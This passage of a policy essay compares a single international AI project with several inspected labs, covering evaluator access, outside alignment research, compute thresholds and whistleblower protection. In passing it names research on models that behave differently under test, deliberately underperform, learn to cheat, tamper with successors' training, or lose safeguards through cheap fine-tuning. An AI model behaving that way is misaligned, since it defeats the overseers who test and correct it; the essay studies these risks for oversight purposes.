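The effect of a single international project on redactions is harder to predict. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence because it might help other developers go faster. A true monopoly would not have this reason, but officials could remove the same passages on security grounds, to keep them from a country outside the treaty. A court or journalist might find those grounds harder to challenge than a company's commercial ones.

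A state can require a private lab to open its records to auditors and punish it for refusing. An international project set up by treaty would normally be immune from national courts, so they could not force it to do the same. An evaluator whom the project turned away would have to persuade a member government to raise the matter, and that government would need enough votes to compel access.

Member states could avoid this by writing access into the treaty. The United Nations offers a modest precedent, because its General Assembly appoints a Board of Auditors made up of the heads of three countries' national audit offices. An AI treaty could create a similar board and add technical experts. It could also waive the project's immunity in disputes about access, or send those disputes to an independent tribunal whose rulings bind the managers. Without a waiver or a tribunal, a right of access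 would depend on the goodwill of the governments that run the project.

### Five labs or one

If labs decide independently, having more of them raises the chance that at least one gives evaluators real access but lowers the chance that all of them do. Suppose there are five labs, each with a 60% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, and the chance that all five agree is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With a single project, both chances are 60%, because that project is the whole frontier.

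On average, evaluators would see 60% of the frontier developers whether there were five labs or one project. But with one project they would see everything or nothing, while with five labs they would nearly always see some developers and rarely see all of them.

Which is better depends on what auditors are trying to learn. One open lab may be enough to find out whether a common alignment method works, or to develop a better way of testing, but it doesn't help if the dangerous model is in a closed lab. The 8% matters most to someone who fears that any one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, while someone who fears that the public will know nothing at all will care more about the 99%.

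The 60% is invented, and the assumption that labs decide independently is doubtful. Altman made his promise in response to Amodei's, which suggests that one lab's openness can lead others to follow. If all five labs copied one leader, they would behave like a single project and both chances would be 60%. OpenAI's narrower terms suggest that real labs copy each other only partly.

| Assumption about the five labs | At least one gives real access | All five do |
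|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently, with a 60% chance | 99% | 8% |
| All copy one leader, which has a 60% chance | 60% | 60% |
| A law raises each lab's independent chance to 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| A law guarantees access at four labs; the fifth is abroad, with a 60% chance | 100% | 60% |

A binding law would have its largest effect on the chance that auditors can see inside all five labs. If the law made each lab 90% likely to comply, that chance would rise from 8% to 59%, almost the same as for a single project that grants access voluntarily. But governments able to pass such a law might also agree on an equally strong treaty clause for a single project. If the project were 90% likely to obey that clause, the chance of complete access would be 90%, compared with 59% for the five labs.

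A good law would make each of the five labs more likely to grant access. Their decisions would also no longer be independent, because one regulator with real penalties could check every lab and act against any that refused. If every lab complied, evaluators would see the whole frontier, whether it consisted of one project or several labs. With several labs, they could also compare one with another, which a single project doesn't allow.

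The difficulty with inspecting separate labs is then jurisdiction, since a Chinese developer working only in China could ignore an American law. If the law guaranteed access at four labs and the fifth could decide whether to allow it, the chance of seeing all five would be back to 60%. A treaty covering every country with a frontier developer could require access everywhere without merging the labs. Its inspectors could then ask national courts to enforce that access against private companies. Such enforcement is harder to arrange when the developer is itself a treaty body.

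## What independent alignment researchers could still do

Inspectors and evaluators mostly answer questions set by law or contract, while academics and non-profit researchers can choose their own. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that academics can have the expertise, perspective and independence to scrutinise models that take enormous computing power to train. But they usually lack enough access to those models.

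### What they can use now

Anyone willing to pay can send text to most frontier models through a public interface and study the answers. This is enough to answer many questions about behaviour, such as whether a model flatters its users or acts differently when a prompt hints at a test. But researchers can't always tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it, and they can't repeat an experiment once the company changes or retires the model.

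OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give approved researchers free credit to use their models, but with no more access than a paying customer has. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders' access often stops at this level and depends on the developer's discretion. Their examples of outsiders with deeper access are all evaluators: the American and British government testing institutes, METR and Apollo Research.

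Researchers can do much more with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, though the best of these models are some months behind the frontier. They can read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and change them to see what happens. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

Outside researchers have found evidence, without asking a developer's permission, that the usual safety training is shallow. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several of their experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new examples are harmless.

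Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the checkpoints, so they can't show how a model acquired a bad habit. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so most of the improvement apparently came after pretraining. To find out whether the later training had also taught the models to cheat, a researcher would need checkpoints from before and after it.

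A few groups release everything. EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo models come with their training data and many checkpoints, but they are far weaker than frontier models.

| Research question | What it requires | Where an independent researcher can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model behave differently when it seems to be under test? | Many queries to a current model | Public interfaces |
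| Does anything inside the model reveal that it is deceiving a user? | Activations, and the ability to alter them | Open-weight models |
| How easily can someone train away its safeguards? | The weights, or permission to fine-tune | Open-weight models; some companies' fine-tuning services |
| Which training examples taught it to cheat, and when? | Training data, checkpoints and the means to retrain | A few much weaker, fully open models |
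| Does an unreleased model tamper with its successor's training? | The internal model and records of its use | Only inside the company, with its consent |

Results from weaker models may not hold for frontier models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses training techniques whose benefits grow with scale. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university that tested it on the small run might reasonably drop it. Alignment methods could follow the same pattern, or they could work well on small models and fail on large ones. Researchers would need to run at least some experiments on large models to find out.

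### Four reasons for secrecy

Developers may withhold what these experiments need because of commercial advantage, misuse, rivalry between states, or embarrassment. They rarely admit to the last.

A single project would do most to remove commercial advantage as a reason for secrecy. Competition usually leads labs to keep secret how much computing is behind each model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that disclosing Anthropic's figures would have some downside for the company. Some commercial secrecy would still remain in MacAskill's design, because companies would compete for the contracts and the project could let them commercialise its inventions.

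Competing labs can also loosen this kind of secrecy themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Although he calls such disclosures rare, and a loss curve is much less useful to an alignment researcher than a checkpoint, each company disclosed information it had kept from the other.

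If someone can remove a model's safeguards for $200, publishing the weights of a model that can help design a biological weapon is a bad idea, whoever owns it. MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, would make this quite a strong reason for secrecy, because it counts a model as secure only if nobody could realistically alter it into an unsafe one. No open-weight model with shallow safety training would meet that standard. A model that outsiders could fine-tune through an interface might not meet it either, because Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections that way. Unless safeguards become much harder to train away, the project would have grounds to refuse some of the experiments that showed their weakness.

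Rivalry between states would probably become a stronger reason for secrecy. American companies already have to protect their models from foreign spies, but a project owned by governments would turn trade secrets into state secrets. A government can prosecute a leaker, whereas a company would usually sue. A researcher's nationality might also matter more than the quality of their proposal. Even Brundage, who wants an unusually open project, describes his proposed project as a "sponge" that would take in algorithmic ideas from around the world and let only some of them back out. If every major power joined, they would have less reason for secrecy, though they would still worry about terrorists and each other.

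Embarrassment would still be a motive for hiding bad results, and it might be a stronger one. A company that admits a failure may lose customers. The governments behind a single project would have staked their reputations on the claim that it was the safe way to build AI, so they would all be embarrassed if an outsider discovered that its main alignment method didn't work. One government might still leak the discovery to damage another. But officials would also find it easier to hide an embarrassing result by citing security, because security concerns would apply to nearly everything the project did.

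This is a practical problem because all four reasons can apply to the same document. Suppose a training record shows that a model learned to cheat. It may also reveal a valuable training method, a way to provoke dangerous behaviour, and how much computing power the developer has. Whoever refuses to release it can cite the most acceptable reason. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, but a professor who never gets the record has nothing to report. A good access rule would require the developer to give its reason in writing and let an outsider check whether removing a few passages would be enough to address it.

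### CERN's rule

People who want a "CERN for AI" often have CERN's openness in mind. Article II of CERN's 1953 convention bars the organisation from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them generally available. The first rule makes the second much easier to keep, since an organisation that does no military work has little to classify.

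An AI project would find it hard to adopt either rule in full. CERN's founders could exclude military work because they were setting up a laboratory for fundamental physics, and findings such as the mass of the Higgs boson have no military use. A general-purpose model that finds flaws in software is useful to an army even if its developers intended it for hospitals. Brundage defines his project as civilian, but says military use is one of the things he is least sure about, and he considers allowing defensive military work. A civilian clause also does little to restrain anyone who has a copy of the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

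Some proposals depart much further from CERN's publication rule than others. MAGIC's vetting and threats of prison are close to the opposite of CERN's practice. MacAskill's draft treaty gives the project ownership of its intellectual property and no duty to publish. Brundage wants the project to share scientific breakthroughs with the public as it proceeds, but not the weights and not all of the algorithms.

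A treaty could still borrow CERN's default of open publication, requiring the project to publish its alignment findings unless it could show that a particular passage would help someone steal or misuse a model. Commercial value and embarrassment wouldn't be reasons to withhold anything. This would be a large improvement on the drafts, but it would leave difficult cases because alignment and capability research overlap. Training models on human feedback began largely as alignment work, and it also helped turn raw text predictors into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Officials reviewing a similar discovery inside the project might well decide to keep it secret.

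### Research without the weights

Structured access could let outsiders do much of what they can do with open weights. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) sets out the idea and describes two ways to study a model's internals. In one, the researcher writes an analysis program, the developer runs it on the model, and the researcher gets the results. In the other, approved researchers work with the internals directly through an online interface and agree not to share anything that would help somebody rebuild the model.

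For example, suppose a researcher thinks that a pattern of activations appears when a model deliberately does badly on a test. She can use an open-weight model to develop a probe, a small program that looks for the pattern, and then send it to the developer of a frontier model. The developer runs the probe while the model answers several thousand test questions and returns a score for each. She learns whether her idea holds for the frontier model, and the developer doesn't have to share the weights or raw activations.

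Companies could also give outside researchers deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says companies could offer evaluators full access to activations and gradients (which show how small changes would affect a model's output), as well as fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator chooses. Non-disclosure agreements and secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer) could limit leaks. Companies could offer academics the same tools. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that credentialed researchers could download some models that are too risky to release to everyone.

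These arrangements work best when a researcher already knows what to measure. Much research on a model's internals is exploratory, and someone may try fifty small experiments in an afternoon before finding one worth pursuing. If each experiment needs approval, the same work could take a year. An online interface is much better for exploratory work than sending in programs, but it also reveals more about the model, so a cautious developer would offer it to fewer people.

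The developer also learns what outsiders are looking for, and perhaps what they have found, before anyone else. It could then fix the problem, or it could train the model to pass that particular test without fixing the problem. The researcher also has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model. To address this, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in advance and have an independent auditor check that the model in the experiment matched it. Brundage thinks a key challenge is letting sceptical outsiders verify a system's safety without weakening its security, and he has thought about starting an organisation to work on it.

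Somebody also has to choose the researchers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* asks how structured access can reach a diverse range of institutions without entrenching existing inequalities. A well-known laboratory with a security officer will get approval more easily than an unknown student, and so will a researcher whose last paper the developer liked. Shevlane's proposed central hub could help. It would host models from many developers and employ experts to make standard decisions about who may use which capabilities.

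Such a hub would be useful under both arrangements. It would let researchers run the same experiment on the models of several labs. A single project would need it even more, because the project's managers would otherwise control all research on frontier models. The hub would need its own budget and copies of the models in a secure facility that the managers couldn't simply switch off. Otherwise, the project could end an unwelcome line of research by closing a researcher's account. Governments that had worked hard to keep the weights in one place might not like having copies elsewhere.

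### What a compute threshold would leave to outsiders

Outsiders would not need to ask for access if they could train comparable models themselves. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, member countries would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and other countries would have to observe the same threshold to stay in good standing. Universities and companies could freely train models below that threshold.

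This would have left independent researchers a lot they could do in 2026. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A company could therefore have trained most of that year's Claude models without asking the project, while staying at least a factor of ten below the limit. The very largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

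Universities couldn't have afforded training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, that run costs about $140 million, and one at the treaty's limit would cost $1.4 billion. Independent researchers would benefit mainly because companies could go on selling and releasing models below the limit, which outsiders could study as they do now.

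But a threshold that leaves so much to outsiders also defeats the purpose of the monopoly. McCandlish says that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ alone left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, and one ten times as high would hardly have done better. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ as the threshold for regulating large developers. A single project that wanted sole control of models like those of 2026 would have to start with a similar threshold and keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

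Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If the project kept its limit on training runs at 10²⁷ operations, outsiders could legally train more capable models every year. After four years, a run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing at the start. To hold the permitted capability constant, the project would have to lower the limit to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations over those four years, and a run at the limit would then cost about $17 million instead of $1.4 billion.

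A falling threshold would therefore let outsiders build the best permitted model more and more cheaply, and eventually a well-funded university might manage it. They could train it with and without a suspected flaw, keep every checkpoint, and publish all the data, which hardly anyone can do with a strong model now. But the best permitted model would stay equally capable while the project's own models improved. If the project pressed on, outsiders would be studying something like a 2026 model while the project ran a superintelligence. If it paused for safety reasons, the gap would stop growing and outsiders' results would stay relevant for longer.

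Lower thresholds also cover more people. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a draft American bill that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. He warned that it would eventually affect far smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, such thresholds could also cover university clusters. The draft treaty doesn't specify whether someone who fine-tunes an existing model must count the operations its maker used. If they must, a student making a minor change to a large open-weight model might need an international organisation's approval.

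The pressure to restrict training could extend to publishing. backslashN points out that one proposed agreement, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit it. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing a more efficient method helps anyone with a hidden cluster. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thinks this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require, and guesses that a model like Anthropic's strongest would still take about 10²⁶ operations to train with the latest methods. The lower that number falls, the more reason a project would have to restrict papers on efficient training, including alignment papers that also reveal ways to train more efficiently.

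MacAskill's draft lets the project change the threshold, and the United States apparently has enough votes to do so alone. The project would therefore decide how capable a model its critics could build without its permission. It would be fairer to have a separate body decide, with a year's notice of any change and a licence for researchers who need to exceed the threshold in a secure data centre.

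With inspected labs, a university whose run crossed the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations might only have to publish a safety plan or admit an auditor before going ahead. A strict regulator might insist on approving the run first, but it would have no models of its own to protect from the results.

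## Protection for whistleblowers and dissenting staff

A developer's staff already have the access that outside researchers must ask for, and they are often the first to learn that something is wrong. If they tell anyone, they risk losing their jobs, and sometimes being sued or losing shares worth a fortune. Employees of today's labs have some legal protection, with large gaps, while those of a treaty organisation would depend mostly on the protections its founders gave them.

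### From exit agreements to whistleblower law

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused, though he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause about shares and that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

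The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed.

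California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers partial protection. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees are therefore protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger is very large.

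SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a problem while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. The new provisions don't cover contractors. SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Since most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold, a company could conceivably reach the frontier without its staff gaining these rights.

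The law is fairly strong for those it covers. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

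European law covers many more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, protects former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders as well as current staff. They can report to the company or to an authority such as the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

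To be protected, a European whistleblower has to report a breach of the law, not just a danger. But the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so careless safety work might count as a breach. The bigger problem is that most of the people who build frontier models work in the United States, where a European court would struggle to get a fired employee their job back.

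Congress could fill some of these gaps by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect them when they report failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken. A successful claimant could be reinstated with double back pay.

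The bill has not become law. *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026. Two weeks later, House Speaker Mike Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced.

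| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors, shareholders and others | A breach of the AI Act | The company or a public authority; the public in some cases |
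| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager |

None of these clearly protects an employee who gives information to an independent evaluator. This omission matters because evaluators now work inside the labs and talk with staff every day.

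### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's independent analysis (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

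A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported worries about how well people could monitor OpenAI's new Astra model. They also denied dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs didn't require. They wrote that the company's policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and that Korbak had believed he was following them. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

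Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

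OpenAI rejected this. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and denied that the company had punished them for speaking out, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also agreed with the letter's requests for embedded outside auditors, models that people can monitor, and open discussion with outside safety researchers.

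Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled and Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review that tested either account. An employer may have decent reasons for keeping such details private, including the privacy of the people it dismissed. A lab also needs to control what information it shares, even with a trusted evaluator. Wang's case, as she describes it, has little to do with METR.

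OpenAI's vagueness about the dismissals does harm whether or not they were fair. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Staff who don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal have good reason to avoid all such conversations. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators, without commenting on the three dismissals.

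The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the assessors it announced in November, but its agreements with those assessors restrict conversations with staff.

SB 53 would probably not have helped the researchers, because METR isn't on its list of people an employee may report to. They also describe themselves as doing their jobs rather than as whistleblowers reporting a danger. They could still sue OpenAI for wrongful dismissal, and unless their contracts sent the dispute to private arbitration, a court could make the company hand over the records of its investigation.

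### A warning to the New York City Council

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of social media posts in which he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Some members of Congress responded by calling for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Coxon testified on 5 October to the New York City Council, not to Congress.

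He told the council that the companies had a startup mindset of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them later, as ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports. He said that might work for a photo-sharing app, but not for the most powerful technology ever built. He thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described a reckless culture.

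Coxon offered a judgement about the companies rather than revealing a hidden document or a particular broken rule. Whistleblower laws protect specific reports to specific authorities, so they would do little for someone like him, even though people call him a whistleblower. He was free to speak mainly because he had left and because no law made his opinions secret. Within days of his resignation, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

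The council could also pressure the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the office of council speaker Julie Menin warned that they could face subpoenas, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not responded to its requests. The unit answered the subpoena but was unlikely to send anyone, Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. At the hearing, Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

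Menin has also proposed giving whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of any fines the city recovers. The money would help make up for a lost career, but a warning like Coxon's would earn nothing, because a forecast of disaster doesn't lead to a fine.

### Employers that national courts can't reach

New York's city council can threaten a company with a subpoena, but it can't do the same to the United Nations, even though the UN has its headquarters in the city. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity in a particular case. Its premises and archives are also off limits to national authorities. The purpose is sensible enough, since a host country whose courts could give orders to an international organisation would have more control over it than the other members.

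Since staff of international organisations can't sue in national courts, most large organisations give them an internal tribunal. UN employees can take a case to the UN Dispute Tribunal and then appeal to the UN Appeals Tribunal. CERN, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the ITER fusion project use the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which serves dozens of bodies and decides nearly all cases on written submissions.

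These courts have independent judges, and staff often win. But the judges decide whether the organisation treated an employee lawfully, not whether the employee was right about the danger. Their remedies can also be weak. When the UN Dispute Tribunal cancels a dismissal, it must let the UN pay compensation instead of reinstating the person, and the payment normally can't exceed two years' salary, which an organisation with a large budget could easily afford to get rid of a critic.

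European judges have put some pressure on international organisations to offer staff a fair alternative to national courts. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two contract workers wanted German courts to hear their employment claim against the European Space Agency. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the agency was immune, but an important factor in its decision was that the workers had another reasonable way to protect their rights. An AI project in Europe with no proper tribunal might therefore lose some of its immunity there.

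The US Supreme Court limited immunity in a different way in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private businesses, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Budha Ismail Jam and other local people sued the IFC in Washington, saying the plant had polluted the air, land and water they depended on.

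The IFC argued that a 1945 American law gave it the nearly complete immunity that foreign governments had at the time. The Court disagreed, ruling seven to one that the law gives international organisations the same immunity that foreign governments have now. Since 1976, people have been able to sue foreign governments in American courts over commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States.

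There are three reasons to doubt that this would help an AI project's staff much, although it sounds promising for the project's critics because the project would presumably sell access to its models. First, Jam eventually lost because the lower courts decided that his case was really about conduct in India. Second, American courts have treated an organisation's employment of its own administrative staff as non-commercial, notably in *Broadbent v. Organization of American States* (1980). Third, the Supreme Court noted that an organisation's founders can write a different level of immunity into its charter, so governments that wanted a secretive AI project could give it full immunity.

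### Reporting wrongdoing inside the United Nations

In 2018, the UN's Joint Inspection Unit reviewed the whistleblower policies of 28 UN organisations. The inspectors, Eileen Cronin and Aicha Afifi, found that none of the policies met all their standards for good practice. Staff often kept quiet about misconduct because they feared retaliation or doubted that anyone would act. The inspectors were particularly worried about complaints against the head of an organisation, since few organisations had a clear procedure for investigating one. They also wanted staff to have an independent appeal when an ethics office rejected their complaint of retaliation.

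The UN Secretariat's policy lets staff report to an outsider only in narrow circumstances. Something serious must be at stake, such as a significant threat to public health. The employee must also have a good reason for not relying on internal channels, for instance that they reported the matter internally and heard nothing for six months. Six months is too long to wait if an employee is worried about a model that an international AI project plans to start using next week.

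One example is Anders Kompass, a director at the UN human rights office in Geneva. In July 2014 he gave French diplomats a confidential UN report in which boys in the Central African Republic described sexual abuse by French soldiers. French prosecutors soon opened an investigation. In April 2015 Kompass's superiors suspended him for passing on the report, which identified the victims.

The UN Dispute Tribunal ordered the UN to lift the suspension less than three weeks later. The Guardian had reported the story by then, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon later appointed an independent panel. In December 2015 the panel described the UN's response to the abuse as a gross institutional failure. Internal investigators cleared Kompass the next month. He resigned later in 2016, complaining that the officials responsible had faced no consequences.

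Kompass's case partly resembles the dispute at OpenAI, in that an employee gave sensitive information to an outside body with a legitimate interest in it and the employer objected to how he had done it. Kompass had one advantage, a tribunal that ruled quickly and in public. But the outside pressure came from a French investigation and a newspaper. An international AI project might have no equivalent of the French prosecutors, because each member government would share responsibility for whatever had gone wrong.

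### Gofman and Tamplin

The United States has already put a dangerous technology under a single government employer. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power, and paid for much of the research on how radiation affects health. In 1963 it asked John Gofman, a chemist and physician, to set up a biomedical division at the Livermore weapons laboratory to do some of that research.

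In October 1969 Gofman and his colleague Arthur Tamplin told an engineering conference in San Francisco that federal radiation limits were much too high. They calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted average dose, there would be about 16,000 extra cancer cases a year. They later doubled this figure, and they wanted the limit cut at least tenfold. The AEC replied that nuclear power would never expose the public to anything like the permitted dose. This was a fair point about how many deaths to expect, but it didn't explain why the limit should stay so high.

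Edmund Muskie, a senator from Maine, gave them a hearing in November 1969. His subcommittee dealt with air and water pollution and had no responsibility for the AEC. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the AEC and also championed nuclear power. The Joint Committee also heard the two men, early in 1970, but its leaders were hostile.

Over the next few years Tamplin lost nearly all his research staff, and the AEC stopped funding Gofman's work on chromosomes and cancer. Gofman left Livermore in 1973 and went back to teaching at Berkeley. He and Tamplin saw the cuts as retaliation, while officials gave other reasons, such as budgets and the quality of the work.

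In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that exposure at the permitted level would probably cause about 6,000 cancer deaths a year, within a range of 3,000 to 15,000, and judged the limit unnecessarily high. So Gofman and Tamplin had probably overestimated the danger but were right that the limit was too high. By then the AEC had also proposed far stricter limits on what reactors could release.

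They got a fair hearing because Congress had a second committee with an interest in the subject and no stake in the AEC's success. Having a rival weapons laboratory didn't help them, since the AEC funded both Los Alamos and Livermore. This is a warning for any AI project whose staff could complain only to its governing council. The council would have approved the budget, defended the project to the public, and perhaps chosen the alignment method that the complaint was about.

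### What it costs to dissent when there is one employer

An employee who quarrels with a frontier lab today can look for work at another one. This makes speaking up less risky and gives the lab a reason to treat critics decently, because other staff may leave with them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a safety researcher earns $1 million a year and would need six months to find a similar job at a rival lab. Dismissal would cost her about $500,000. If only one organisation could build frontier AI and her best alternative were a university post paying $200,000, she would lose $800,000 a year, or $4 million over five years, eight times as much. A treaty organisation would probably pay less than a lab, which would reduce the financial loss. But she would still lose any chance of working on the strongest models, which many alignment researchers care about more than the money.

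International civil servants in the United States usually live there on a visa that depends on their job, so a foreign critic dismissed from the project might also have to move her family to another country. A foreign employee of a private lab can have the same problem, but a rival lab could take over as her visa sponsor.

A dissenter of any nationality could also face prison under a design like MAGIC, which would use that threat to enforce its non-disclosure agreements.

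Having several labs doesn't fully protect staff who speak out. Unvested shares can keep an unhappy employee quiet for years, and a rival may not want to hire somebody known for talking to outsiders. A single project might do better in some respects. It would have no share price to protect, and it could give scientists permanent contracts like those of senior civil servants. Staff on loan from a national government could return to their old jobs if they fell out with the managers, and they would have somebody powerful to complain to. How well this worked would depend on whether their government wanted to know about the problem or had agreed to hide it.

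### What a charter could add

The simplest improvement would be for the charter to waive the project's immunity for retaliation claims brought by staff and contractors. Leaving the waiver to the project's director wouldn't be enough, because the director might be the person accused. With a waiver in the charter, a dismissed researcher could go to a national court, which could order the project to produce documents. But in most cases this would probably be an American court, and the other members might not want American judges deciding which of the project's secrets to disclose.

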